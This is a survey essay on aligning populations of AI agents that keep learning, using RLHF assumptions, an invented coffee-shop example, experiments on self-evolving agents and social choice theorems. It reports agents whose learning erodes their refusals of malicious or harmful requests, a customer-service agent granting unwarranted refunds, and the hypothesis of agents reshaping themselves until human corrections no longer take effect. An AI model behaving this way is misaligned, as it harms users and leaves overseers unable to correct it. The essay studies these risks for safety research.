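# Aligning populations of AI agents that keep learning: can the one-principal approach extend to many different learners?

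## What does aligning one system to one principal assume?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system behave well by the values of a person, an institution, or humanity as a whole. The system's *principal* is the person or body whose wishes it should carry out. The *objective* is what the principal wants, put in a form that a machine can pursue, usually a number to maximise. Alignment research has mostly dealt with one system pursuing one objective for one principal, which is called the single-principal framing. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, found that much of the technical work on catastrophic risk from AI concerned a single person and a single system. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, similarly remarked that people typically think of alignment as a property of individual agents.

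Companies now release AI agents, which are systems that use tools such as a browser or a payment account to carry out tasks over many steps. These agents run on different models and work for different customers, and some keep learning after release. Many agents that share an environment and affect one another form a *population*, even if no one planned them as a group. Whether the one-principal approach can extend to a population depends on what it assumes. Those assumptions are easiest to see in a widely used training method.

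### The two-party case

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer shows people alternative outputs from a model and records which they prefer. The developer then fits a reward function, which scores every output, to those choices and trains the model to produce outputs that score highly. Inferring scores from choices requires a theory of how people choose. The most common is Boltzmann rationality (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*), under which the probability that a person picks option $c$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$, where $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is the utility the person expects from the option and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ people choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows they come closer to choosing the best option every time. If $\beta$ is 1 and two answers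 differ by one unit of expected utility, people should pick the better one about 73% of the time, so a developer who sees a 73% share can infer a gap of one unit.

The procedure produces an aligned system only if five other assumptions hold. The choices must express one objective and belong to one principal. The system must not change after the developer checks it. The developer must be able to judge the system's behaviour without knowing what other systems are doing. And when the developer finds a fault, the correction must reach every copy. Few researchers would defend all five as facts, but these simplifications probably cause few problems for a chatbot that answers one user at a time from one company's servers.

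A single objective is hard to find even in one person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that learning a reward from someone's choices treats that person's preferences as static, complete, and independent of context and other people. If preferences change or conflict across contexts, it is unclear what the system should be aligned with. They propose aligning it with the standards that fit its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of with preferences. Their objection applies even to a single AI system, so it does not by itself count against extending the one-principal approach to populations. But populations make the objection harder to answer, because one person's preferences can depend on what other people's agents do. For example, what a shop owner wants from a pricing agent depends on what competitors' agents are charging.

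The principal need not be one human. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is organised and united enough for a system to model it as one person, but they leave open when a real institution qualifies. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020) considers a robot that acts on behalf of several humans who want different things. The game is then no longer fully cooperative, because no behaviour can match everyone's preferences perfectly and a person may gain by misreporting their own.

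Commercial practice already departs from the one-principal assumption. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. Under it, the model should give each appropriate trust and weight. Still, one company wrote the guidance for weighing them, so the arrangement is closer to one principal with delegates than to several principals who bargain as equals. Agents from rival companies have no common author for such guidance.

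The third assumption is that once a developer has tested and approved a model, the approval holds for as long as the model is in use. Critch and Krueger allowed for this assumption failing. They count a system becoming uncontrollable while in use as a deployment event, just like the release of a system that was uncontrollable from the start, because the loss of control from then on may be similar. Some official guidance now also separates testing from operation. The companion report to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists ten principles for managing agents, with "Validated Deployment" under testing and "Runtime Assurance" under operation. It also puts "Multi-Agent Stability" under testing, which implies that checking each agent alone may miss something.

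*Why multi-agent safety is important*, a forum post by Akbir, illustrates what testing an AI system in isolation may miss by comparing a new system to a child on its first day at school. If the child gets wet in the playground, the cause may be rain or a new kid with a water gun, and only the kid will listen to a request to stop. A developer who tests a system in isolation treats other agents like the rain, as part of an environment that can't respond to the system. The test also assumes that its situations resemble those the system will meet later. This becomes doubtful once other agents react to what the system does, especially agents that nobody had built at the time of the test.

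People can correct an AI system only if they can reach it. Critch and Krueger define control as the human ability to keep or regain command of a situation when the usual ways of understanding and instructing a system have failed, for example by shutting the system down, repairing it or dismantling it. They observe that the internet has no owner and no easy off switch, and that turning a system off stops being realistic once something like food distribution depends on it. Anthropic wants its models not to undermine human oversight because any version might turn out to have harmful values, and people need to find and correct the flaw before it spreads. A company that serves one set of weights from its own servers can replace them everywhere at once, but this doesn't change a rival's model, a copy that a customer runs elsewhere, or any notes that an agent wrote for its own later use while the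 flaw was present.

### One or many people, one or many systems

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, and they classify it by the number of stakeholders and then the number of systems. In single/single delegation, one person or institution hands a task to one system, such as a personal assistant. In single/multi delegation, one stakeholder uses several systems, as when a company runs a fleet of delivery robots. In multi/single delegation, several stakeholders share one system, as when the residents of a city share one traffic-control system. In multi/multi delegation, many stakeholders delegate to many systems. This last category includes populations of agents that serve different principals.

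Critch and Krueger count algorithms as several systems if they run on physically or virtually separate units, with dense connections within each unit and sparse connections between units. By that test, a thousand copies of one model can count as a thousand systems if they exchange little information, or as something closer to a single system if they share everything they learn.

The word "alignment" also becomes ambiguous when there are several systems, which is why Critch and Krueger prefer to write about delegation. For one system and one person, the meaning is reasonably clear. For a set of systems, it could mean that each one is aligned with its own stakeholder, or that the set as a whole is aligned. A market in which every agent obeys its owner is aligned in the first sense. Whether it is aligned in the second is an open question, because someone would first have to decide with whom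 the whole market should be aligned.

Single/single delegation also tends not to last, which Critch and Krueger call the multiplicity thesis. Outsiders will want some control over any powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it, so one stakeholder becomes several. The creators also have a commercial reason to duplicate the system and sell it, and other research groups have reasons to replicate its abilities, so one system becomes several too. A breakthrough in single/single delegation can therefore lead to the release of several systems for several customers, and the work that went into each will not have accounted for how they interact.

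How much this matters depends on whether people can sort out the interactions afterwards. Critch and Krueger give examples for both views. An optimist can point to the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of ozone-depleting chemicals 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, or to the loosely organised engineers who govern the internet's basic protocols. A pessimist can point to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Critch and Krueger attribute to trading algorithms that competing parties ran against one another. They do not predict which view is right and argue only that preparing is wise. Some later writers go further and claim that two-party training cannot scale to billions of agents. Critch and Krueger also regard single/single alignment as the first and simplest prerequisite for everything else, so although they argue that solving the two-party problem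 is not enough, they give no reason to stop working on it.

### How agents change, and how they come to differ

The classification is based on the number of agents and does not cover *continual learning*, which is change in an agent's behaviour after release. The most familiar form is further training, in which a developer uses records of the agent's work to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. This can affect everything the model does, and nobody can tell how by reading the weights directly.

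An agent can also change while its weights stay fixed, by storing memories of earlier tasks or writing down skills as instructions. In Chassang's simulation, for example, agents farm hops or barley, trade with one another to make beer, and decide how much beer to send to humans and how much to use for expansion. Each has a short constitution, an ordered list of principles in plain language. The simplest version tells the agent to return at least 50% of its beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. After each round, the agent uses a language model to revise the list based on the results. Repeated revision for performance can weaken the sharing rule, merge it into a growth target, or crowd it out with farming tips, because the list's length is limited. This kind of change at least leaves a text that a human can inspect.

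The last way an agent's behaviour can change is through other agents. Akbir describes systems that imitate a more successful neighbour, which changes their behaviour without updating their weights. Chassang finds it plausible that something like this happened in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On his reading, deviant agents used resources such as message boards, along with visible successes, to win other agents over to their outlook. He thinks their ideas spread even though, as far as the official reports suggest, the agents did not copy themselves. In practice the routes mix, because an agent can save a message as a memory, and a developer can later train the weights on that memory.

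Agents that learn separately diverge as their experiences differ. They may also run on different underlying models or serve different principals. These differences are independent. For example, a hundred copies of one model can work for a hundred principals who want incompatible things, and one principal can run agents from several suppliers.

Patel's November 2025 podcast interview, *Ilya Sutskever*, gives a concrete picture of such a population. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, asks the listener to imagine releasing a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student that knows very little and goes off to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Release would then involve a period of trial and error, and the developer would never hand over a finished product. This makes safety testing awkward, because the developer can only examine the system while it is still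 a student, but the public will deal with it after it has become a doctor.

Patel added the idea that the copies would pool their learning, so that one model ends up able to do every job in the economy. Sutskever responded by forecasting rapid economic growth, but later in the conversation he described a different outcome. Companies would specialise, one in some complicated area of business and another in litigation, because each would have spent heavily on computation and experience to master its niche and rivals would not want to repeat the effort. Patel objected that the first company with such a learner could put an instance into every job. Sutskever granted that the argument was valid but said his strong intuition went the other way. If the copies pool what they learn, one correction might reach all of them, and so might one error, whereas specialised copies have to be examined one at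 a time.

Sutskever predicted that a system that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away, though agents that keep notes between tasks don't require that breakthrough. Today's agents may also differ less than their brand names suggest. Sutskever told Patel that pre-trained models are pretty much the same because they train on the same data, and that differences begin to emerge only in the training that follows.

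### Three shops

An invented example combines these conditions. Three shops in one town sell the same coffee, and each owner has an agent set the prices. The agents run on models from three different companies, and each learns from every week's sales. At the first shop, the model's supplier retrains the weights on the sales records. At the other two, the weights stay fixed and the agent adds to a file of notes on what sold at what price. Two hundred customers buy through their own agents, which compare offers and remember how each shop has treated them. The town now has a population of 203 agents, each with its own principal, although nobody planned to create one.

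Suppose each owner tested their pricing agent in January and was content with it. By June, the first agent has different weights and the other two have six months of notes. Whether four dollars is a good price for a bag depends on the other two shops' prices and on what the customers' agents remember, so no owner can tell by testing one agent alone. If the company behind the second shop's model ships a version that corrects a fault, the agent's notes stay in the file, and nothing changes at the first or third shop. All three owners may truthfully report that their agents do as they ask, but the customers, who would like cheaper coffee, had no say in those instructions.

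Few experiments reproduce all of this at once, so it helps to know four facts about any study of agents in groups: how many agents it had, whether they differed, what each one kept from one task to the next, and how many principals there were. The number of agents is the easiest to find. Whether they differed is harder to tell, and a study of a hundred copies of one model with the same instructions tests the effect of size but not of variety. If the experimenter wipes an agent's memory after every task and doesn't update its weights, the agent can't accumulate changes, however long the study runs. Assigned roles can make the number of principals misleading. A researcher who writes the wishes of both buyer and seller has simulated two principals, but neither can complain, change their mind or lie about what they want.

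In Chassang's simulated farm economy, half the agents grow barley and half grow hops. In each of the main simulations, they all start with the same type of constitution, then diverge as they revise it and carry the revised text into the next round. The humans who receive the beer, however, form a single beneficiary. The simulation can therefore show competition eroding a commitment to humans, but not what happens when the humans disagree.

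## Does an agent that keeps learning stay aligned?

A population of learning agents can go wrong because there are many of them or because each one learns. The effects of learning are easiest to see in an agent that learns alone, since no other agents affect it.

*The alignment stability problem*, an early forum post, gives a reason to doubt that an agent that keeps learning will stay aligned. A sufficiently intelligent agent with one coherent goal should try to stop that goal from changing. But people have many preferences, so an AI system may have to balance many goals, and its understanding of those goals will probably change if it keeps learning. One commenter replied that value learning, in which a system learns what humans value, had mostly solved the problem, but granted that changes in human values still cause difficulties. The post and the reply were both about hypothetical systems,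 and researchers have since run experiments on real ones.

### Four ways to lose safety

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "misevolution" for cases where an agent's attempts to improve itself lead to harmful results that nobody intended. It examines changes to an agent's model weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). It studies one agent system at a time, each serving one user or organisation.

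For the weights, they tested four Qwen2.5 models trained with Absolute-Zero, in which a model writes its own coding problems and learns by solving them. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points across the four models. The refusal rate for malicious code requests fell much further, from 31.3% to 0.6% in one model and from 32.5% to 5.0% in another. SEAgent, which operates a computer and trains on tasks built around its recent failures, completed the unsafe action in 39.5% of risky situations before training and 55.3% after.

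Practice on coding problems that contained nothing explicitly harmful was enough to weaken the refusals. The cause is less clear, but Shao and colleagues suspect the pressure to optimise for task success. One of the starting models gave safe responses 70.5% of the time before training, 63.5% after training with the original method, and 52.25% when they instead trained it to imitate the correct solutions.

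Memory can have a similar effect while the weights stay fixed. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote notes on strategies that had helped. With the notes, its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of these requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

Shao and colleagues also gave seven models invented work histories in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. For example, a customer service agent whose history linked refunds with happy customers would offer a refund to someone who had only asked about the exchange policy. In one run of 40 cases, an automated judge counted 14 unsafe responses from GPT-5 and 39 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without the histories, no model gave any. Because the researchers wrote most of these histories themselves, the experiment shows how a biased memory affects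 an agent but not how often agents acquire one. In a separate simulation, an agent developed such a bias by itself. Its behaviour was stable for 50 rounds of customer service. Then it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The Absolute-Zero models declined gradually, so periodic tests could catch the decline early, but a monthly test could easily miss a change this sudden.

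The evidence on tools, by contrast, has no starting rate for comparison, so it shows that agents are careless with tools but not that learning made them more careless. In 25 pairs of tasks, the first task led the agent to build a tool and the second gave it a chance to reuse the tool where carelessness was dangerous, such as unpacking an archive that might contain a malicious file path. Eight models behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. In another test, six models had to package public software projects in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, and the most cautious refused only 7.28% of them. Even if learning didn't cause the carelessness, an unsafe tool that an agent keeps can cause harm again later.

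Shao and colleagues tested workflows using AFlow, a program that rearranges an agent's steps to improve its scores. The workflow began as a single step that wrote code. After 20 rounds, it had become three independent attempts followed by a step that picks among them. Refusals of requests for malicious code fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for these requests could be the most harmful one. Someone reading the new workflow would probably see nothing wrong with it.

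The agents also got better at their tasks. The coding agent with notes solved 60% of a sample of 50 software problems, up from 46%, and the new workflow raised accuracy on a coding test from 81.6% to 93.3%. An owner who watched only performance would want to keep the changes that had made the agents less safe.

### Learning from ordinary tasks

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied harmless experience more closely by letting agents collect notes from benign web or household tasks, then giving them harmful tasks. All seven models they tested became less safe on all three benchmarks. On BrowserART, which tests web agents, the share of harmful tasks carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, the researchers replaced the notes with additional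 system instructions of the same length, and the rates returned roughly to their starting levels. Their explanation is that notes from completed tasks record how to act but little about when to refuse. No agent recovered on its own with more experience, and safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps.

Most of these tests use openly harmful requests. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether ordinary adaptation leads to unsafe behaviour when nobody is trying to cause harm. Its agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, health records and finances. In each of 48 sequences, the agent does five tasks it can learn from, then takes five safety tests with learning turned off. Depending on the sequence, it may rewrite its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools. A copy of the agent that never learns takes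 the same tests. The researchers ran the experiment separately with Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

Learning made failures on safety tests more common. Across every test version that the researchers' search generated, the agents that had learned failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and their twins failed 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the learner failed, and in 242 only the twin did. This comparison is fairer than the result on the 720 safety tests, where the learners failed 316 and the twins none. For those, the researchers kept tests that the twin passed and then searched for versions that the learner would fail. Neither result gives failure rates for ordinary use, since the search targeted failures, and one of the tested models, Kimi K2.5, also served as the judge.

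Tools caused the most problems, with failures in 56% of the selected tests, compared with 39% for standing instructions and 37% for memory. One agent wrote itself a tool that removed private details only when the caller asked. This may be convenient for preparing the user's own records, but it is dangerous when the output next goes to an employer.

### Could an agent become impossible to correct?

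In all these cases, people could still delete a bad note or retrain a model. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that an agent might change itself so that corrections no longer work, which they call *structural incorrigibility*. This can happen even if the agent neither resists correction nor wants to, because the changed agent can't take in what people are trying to teach it.

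Their argument concerns agents that can edit the machinery they learn with and that keep edits which improve performance. Such an agent might discard a concept that its tasks never reward, such as consent, so that later corrections involving consent look like noise. It might adopt a rule for accepting edits that rules out any edit that would make it easier to correct. It might also give human feedback less weight. In their simplest example, an agent learns from two signals, which can be written as

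$$\Delta\theta = a\,g_{\text{task}} + b\,g_{\text{human}},$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the change in the agent, $g_{\text{task}}$ and $g_{\text{human}}$ are the changes that task rewards and human corrections call for, and $a$ and $b$ are their weights. If corrections tend to reduce the agent's reward, edits that raise reward may push $b$ towards zero. The agent would then go on processing corrections and scoring well on familiar tests, but the corrections would barely change it.

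The number of corrections also matters, because a very flexible learner that receives only a few can memorise each one as a special case without changing its general behaviour.

One objection is that hard limits on what an agent can do are safer than relying on its ability to learn. Wang and colleagues agree that limits are necessary but point out that limits only constrain present actions and don't guarantee that anyone can teach the agent something new when circumstances change. Another objection is that an agent must be correctable if it receives regular updates. They reply that an update can run without having much effect.

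The argument is coherent, but the evidence for it is thin. Wang and colleagues trained a small classifier up to a fixed budget, let training continue to 2.4 times that budget, and then gave both versions the same correction. The two versions had nearly identical ordinary accuracy. The correction improved the first version's score on new examples by 0.0050 and the second's by 0.0044, a drop of 11.8%, but the margins of error were 0.0039 and 0.0033, so the difference could easily be chance. The classifier also never edited its own learning rule. Wang and colleagues present the experiment only as an illustration. They also cite research on *loss of plasticity*, which has found that neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn from new experience. That research doesn't show that an agent would stop learning from people while it continued to improve at its tasks.

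In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide loosely related evidence from trading agents that learn through notes and written skills. The agents learned a rule over three episodes, then saw two in which it no longer held. None of the nine methods tested was reliably better at revising the rule than an agent that learned nothing. Two episodes may be too few to show a difference, and the agents were responding to a changed market, not a human instruction. A person could also open the file and delete the outdated rule, which makes these agents much easier to correct than the ones Wang and colleagues have in mind. For now, developers can avoid much of the problem by keeping agents in production from modifying their own weights, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises.

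### From one agent to a thousand

Even if each agent rarely drifts, a large population may nearly always contain one that has. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of drifting in a given month, and that each drifts independently of the others. The chance that none of them drifts is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A single agent with this fault rate would drift about once in 83 years. With 1,000 agents, there is a 63% chance that at least one drifts in a given month, and almost no chance that all of them go a year without drifting.

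The 0.1% figure is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Agents built on the same model share its weaknesses, and agents that do similar work will write similar notes. The seven models that Zhao and colleagues tested came from four developers, and harmless experience made every one less safe. This looks more like a common tendency than unrelated accidents. Agents can also cause one another to drift.

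In the extreme case, either all 1,000 agents drift together or none do. The chance of a month without drift is then 99.9%, compared with 37% if the agents drift independently. An average of one agent a month drifts in both cases, but in the extreme case they all drift at once. A town can cope with one shop whose pricing agent starts to overcharge, because customers can go elsewhere and the unusual price stands out. If every shop's agent starts overcharging in the same week, customers have nowhere else to go and no normal price to compare with.

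Isolated faults are therefore often tolerable, and requiring that no agent ever drifts would be too strict for most uses. But a single fault can matter if the agent can do serious damage alone, such as one that controls a power station, or if nobody notices the fault. Averages can hide such faults. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, agents using a method called SkillOpt got worse at an earlier skill in about a fifth of cases. This was slightly less often than agents that learned nothing, but when the SkillOpt agents did get worse, their losses were nearly twice as large. These were losses in trading performance, but an owner who tracked only a fleet's average safety score could miss the same pattern.

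### What repairs an agent, and at what cost?

Shao and colleagues tried a remedy for each kind of change. For the weights, they gave one model a further round of safety training on 1,000 examples. For memory, they told the agent to treat its notes as references and make its own decisions. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to avoid unsafe answers.

| What changed | Safety measure | Before learning | After learning | After the remedy |
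|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Safe responses on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | Refusals of malicious-code requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious-code requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Learning reduced the model's safe responses by 18 out of 400, and renewed training recovered 13 of those, though these numbers are small. The instructions about memory and workflow recovered only about a quarter of what the agents had lost. For tools, telling the best-performing model to assess a project's safety before packaging it raised refusals of malicious projects from 7.28% to 69.0%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals also made agents safer, but the agents then refused some harmless requests.

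A developer can instead check each update before the agent adopts it. Lin and colleagues tested checks for improvement and for damage to earlier skills. Updates that harmed trading performance fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, while missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The checks worked mainly by accepting fewer updates, not by better predicting which ones would help on new tasks. Because "harm" here refers to trading performance, the result shows the effects of selective approval but doesn't measure safety. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a stricter method, in which an update is accepted only if attempts to prove it wrong fail, and reports fewer unsafe updates and better memory performance. Wang and colleagues would also test whether the agent remains as easy to correct as before, and they stress that the agent must not be able to edit this test.

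The most direct remedy is rollback, returning the agent to an earlier version. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends storing every change to an agent's skills so that developers can restore any earlier state almost immediately. Shao and colleagues also recommend rollback but did not test it. The closest measurement comes from Zhao and colleagues' control experiment, in which GPT-4o carried out 51% of harmful web tasks with its notes and 38% when other text replaced them, close to the original 37%. Removing what an agent has learned can therefore restore its safety, at least when everything it learned is in one file.

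Deleting a bad note often doesn't fix an agent, because the agent may have already turned the note into a rule, built the rule into a tool, and shared the tool. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed hundreds of papers and found little evidence on repairing what grew out of a bad update, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. It could return because the agent goes back to the same work that produced it.

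These remedies take more work when every agent has learned something different. One round of safety training covers 1,000 agents that share a set of weights, but if each has its own, the developer needs 1,000 training runs and 1,000 rounds of testing, unless it can merge what the copies have learned. A written warning about memories is easy to send to every agent, but it was among the weaker remedies. Shao and colleagues also found that security instructions for tools helped some models much less than others.

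Approval takes more work as the number of updates grows. The best-performing learning method in Lin and colleagues' comparison already processed 3.6 times as much text as an agent that didn't learn, including the text processed to do the tasks. One check may be enough for an update that all the agents share, but if each agent writes its own updates, each update needs a separate check against what that agent already knows.

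Monitoring may take less work, because one monitor can watch many agents. Das and colleagues built one that reads an agent's reasoning and blocks responses that look dangerous. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. At that rate, 1,000 agents that each did one safe task would set off about 97 false alarms. The monitor did worst on tools, where it caught only 55% of the harmful responses, because a tool can be faulty even when the agent's reasoning looks harmless. It worked only with Kimi K2.5. The researchers couldn't include Grok 4.3 because its full reasoning is encrypted, and a mixed population is likely to contain other models with the same restriction.

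Rolling back an agent is easy, but someone has to decide how far back to go. The second coffee shop's agent had 26 weekly versions of its notes by June. Restoring January's version would remove any fault picked up since then, along with six months of knowledge about what sells. If a fault persists once it appears, the owner can find the last good version with about five tests, by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the range. For 1,000 agents with different notes, that is about 5,000 tests, and each agent would lose different knowledge when rolled back. The owner also needs a test that detects the fault. The company that supplies the model is more likely to have one, but the notes are on the shop's computer.

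## Do impossibility theorems rule out aligning many agents with many people?

To repair an agent that has drifted, its owner has to know what it should have been doing. When several people share an agent, or when many agents affect many people, someone first has to combine what those people want into a target. Economists and philosophers have proved that some reasonable-looking requirements for combining preferences can't all be met at once, and computer scientists have worked out how much people and machines may have to communicate before they agree. Neither kind of result proves that aligning many agents with many people is impossible.

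### A vote that goes in circles

Suppose the three coffee shop owners, Ana, Ben and Cleo, share an agent that orders beans for all of them. It can follow one of three policies: buy the cheapest beans, buy organic beans, or buy from a local roaster. Ana likes the cheapest beans best, then organic, then local. Ben likes organic best, then local, then cheapest. Cleo likes local best, then cheapest, then organic.

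The owners vote on the policies in pairs. Ana and Cleo prefer cheapest to organic, Ana and Ben prefer organic to local, and Ben and Cleo prefer local to cheapest. Every policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one, a pattern called a majority cycle. Whichever policy the agent follows, two of its three principals would prefer the same alternative. If the owners vote on two policies and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the result.

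A reward function also can't represent a cycle. It would have to score cheapest above organic, organic above local, and local above cheapest, and no three numbers can be ordered that way. If a developer pooled the owners' choices and fitted the Boltzmann model used in RLHF, all three policies would get the same score, because each wins one comparison by two to one and loses another by the same margin. Those scores would imply that the owners don't care which beans they get, although all three have firm preferences.

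Cycles aren't inevitable. If three people each rank three policies at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle. The share rises with the number of policies, but real preferences are rarely random. If the owners disagreed only about how much to spend, and each preferred amounts closer to their favourite, a majority would prefer the middle owner's favourite to any other amount.

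In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. His theorem covers any rule that turns the rankings of two or more people into a single group ranking of at least three options, where the group ranking may contain ties but no cycles. Arrow set four conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
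- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting meets the last three but fails the first because some combinations of rankings produce a cycle. Systems that award points for each place in a ranking always produce a group ranking, but people's opinions of a third option can reverse the group's order of the other two.

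The theorem matters only when people have to make a choice together. If each owner had a separate ordering agent, Ana could buy cheap beans and Ben could buy organic ones, and nobody would need a group ranking. Giving every principal their own agent avoids the problem for any decision that affects only that principal. The owners would have to choose together again if, say, the local roaster delivered only when all three shops ordered.

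### Adding up what people want

Arrow's rules use only rankings, which leave out how strongly people feel. Suppose that each owner also rates the policies from 0 to 10:

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Organic | 6 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Local | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The rankings are the same as before, but organic now has the highest total and the cycle is gone. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave a reason to combine preferences this way. Suppose that each person, and the group as a whole, choose consistently among gambles, in the sense of maximising expected utility. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, up to an added constant:

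$$U_{\text{group}} = w_1U_1 + w_2U_2 + \dots + w_nU_n.$$

This helps the one-principal approach because the sum is a single objective, which a developer can give to a system as though it came from one person.

However, the sum is meaningful only if one unit of utility is worth the same for each person. Multiplying all of Cleo's ratings by 1.2 wouldn't change any choice she would make, even among gambles, so a developer can't learn from her choices which scale is right. But it would raise the total for local beans to 17, and the agent would switch to them from organic ones. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if the rule uses how strongly each person feels but can't compare those strengths between people.

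The principals also have to agree on the weights, which Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine. If Ana's ratings count double because her shop buys the most coffee, cheapest wins with 23 points against 22 for organic. Each of the three policies wins under some set of weights, so choosing the weights can amount to choosing the policy. The owners also have a reason to exaggerate, which is the misreporting problem that *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* described. Even if the owners agree on weights, their ratings can go out of date. If Ben's customers lose interest in organic coffee over the summer, someone has to ask him for new ratings.

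### Eckersley's case against a single utility function

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. Eckersley set Arrow's theorem aside because he thought it resulted from two constraints that may not apply to AI systems, namely that one person's preferences can't be compared with another's and that people need a reason to report their preferences honestly. (Arrow's conditions don't include honest reporting. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem deals with strategic voting.) Setting Arrow's theorem aside is reasonable if one designer writes the objective, but both constraints apply when rival shop owners report their preferences to a shared agent.

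Eckersley relied instead on population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One theorem he used, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, derives a cycle from four plausible intuitions. The first is that a small, very happy population is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large. The second is that making the happy people slightly happier and adding a much larger group whose lives are barely worth living doesn't make the outcome worse, since nobody is worse off. The third is that, if the added group is large enough, anyone who values equality should find it at least as good to give everyone the same welfare, just above the added group's level. The fourth is that making everyone slightly happier after that is an improvement. The last three intuitions together imply that a huge population whose lives are barely worth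 living is better than the original happy one, which contradicts the first.

A utility function gives every outcome a number, so it can't represent this cycle and must violate at least one of the four intuitions. Eckersley thought this mattered in practice for systems such as those that help divide doctors' time among patients, because such systems trade off people's length of life, quality of life and fertility.

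Eckersley considered several responses to the theorems. A system could learn its objective from human choices, but the people who supervise it will have the same conflicting intuitions. A designer could set an exchange rate between total and average welfare, but a rate that suits today's population might make the average irrelevant once the population grows. Or the designer could accept one of the unattractive conclusions, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thought this would be irresponsible while people are uncertain and have no political consensus about which one to accept.

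The conflict is a reason to doubt a single objective, whoever supplies it. It can arise in one person who holds all four intuitions, so it doesn't show that many principals are harder to serve than one. Eckersley's remedy is more useful for many principals because it works on any cycle, including the one about coffee beans.

He proposed letting the system be uncertain about its objective. It could then leave some comparisons open, but it would need to leave at least two open in every cycle. Suppose the ordering agent accepts that cheapest beats organic and that organic beats local, and leaves open only the comparison between cheapest and local. Consistency then requires cheapest to beat local, so that comparison isn't open.

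Alternatively, the system could satisfy each comparison with some probability. Any consistent ranking must violate at least one comparison in a cycle. In a cycle of $n$ comparisons, the probabilities of violating each one therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one is $1/n$ or more. For the beans, this means the agent must violate some majority preference at least a third of the time. It can achieve this minimum by picking an owner at random and following that owner's ranking, because each majority preference appears in two of the three rankings.

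The agent still has to act. Eckersley suggested that an uncertain system might wait, ask a human, choose at random or look harder for a clearly better option, though he admitted that none of these is ideal. Asking is sensible with one principal, but with three the agent has to know whom to ask, and always asking Ana would make her the dictator that Arrow's fourth condition excludes. Waiting also affects the outcome, because the shops will run out of coffee.

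Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that those that are uncertain will try to disempower only agents that probably threaten a wide range of objectives. If he was right, uncertainty would protect people whose wishes the designer had left out, but he proved neither conjecture.

### How much communication does agreement take?

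Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. In practice, people who want the same thing often have different beliefs about how to get it, and they have to exchange information before they agree. Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), revised in 2026 as *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as this kind of exchange. The model builds on a 1976 theorem by the economist Robert Aumann, which implies that rational people who start with the same beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing, but Nayebi lets the starting beliefs differ.

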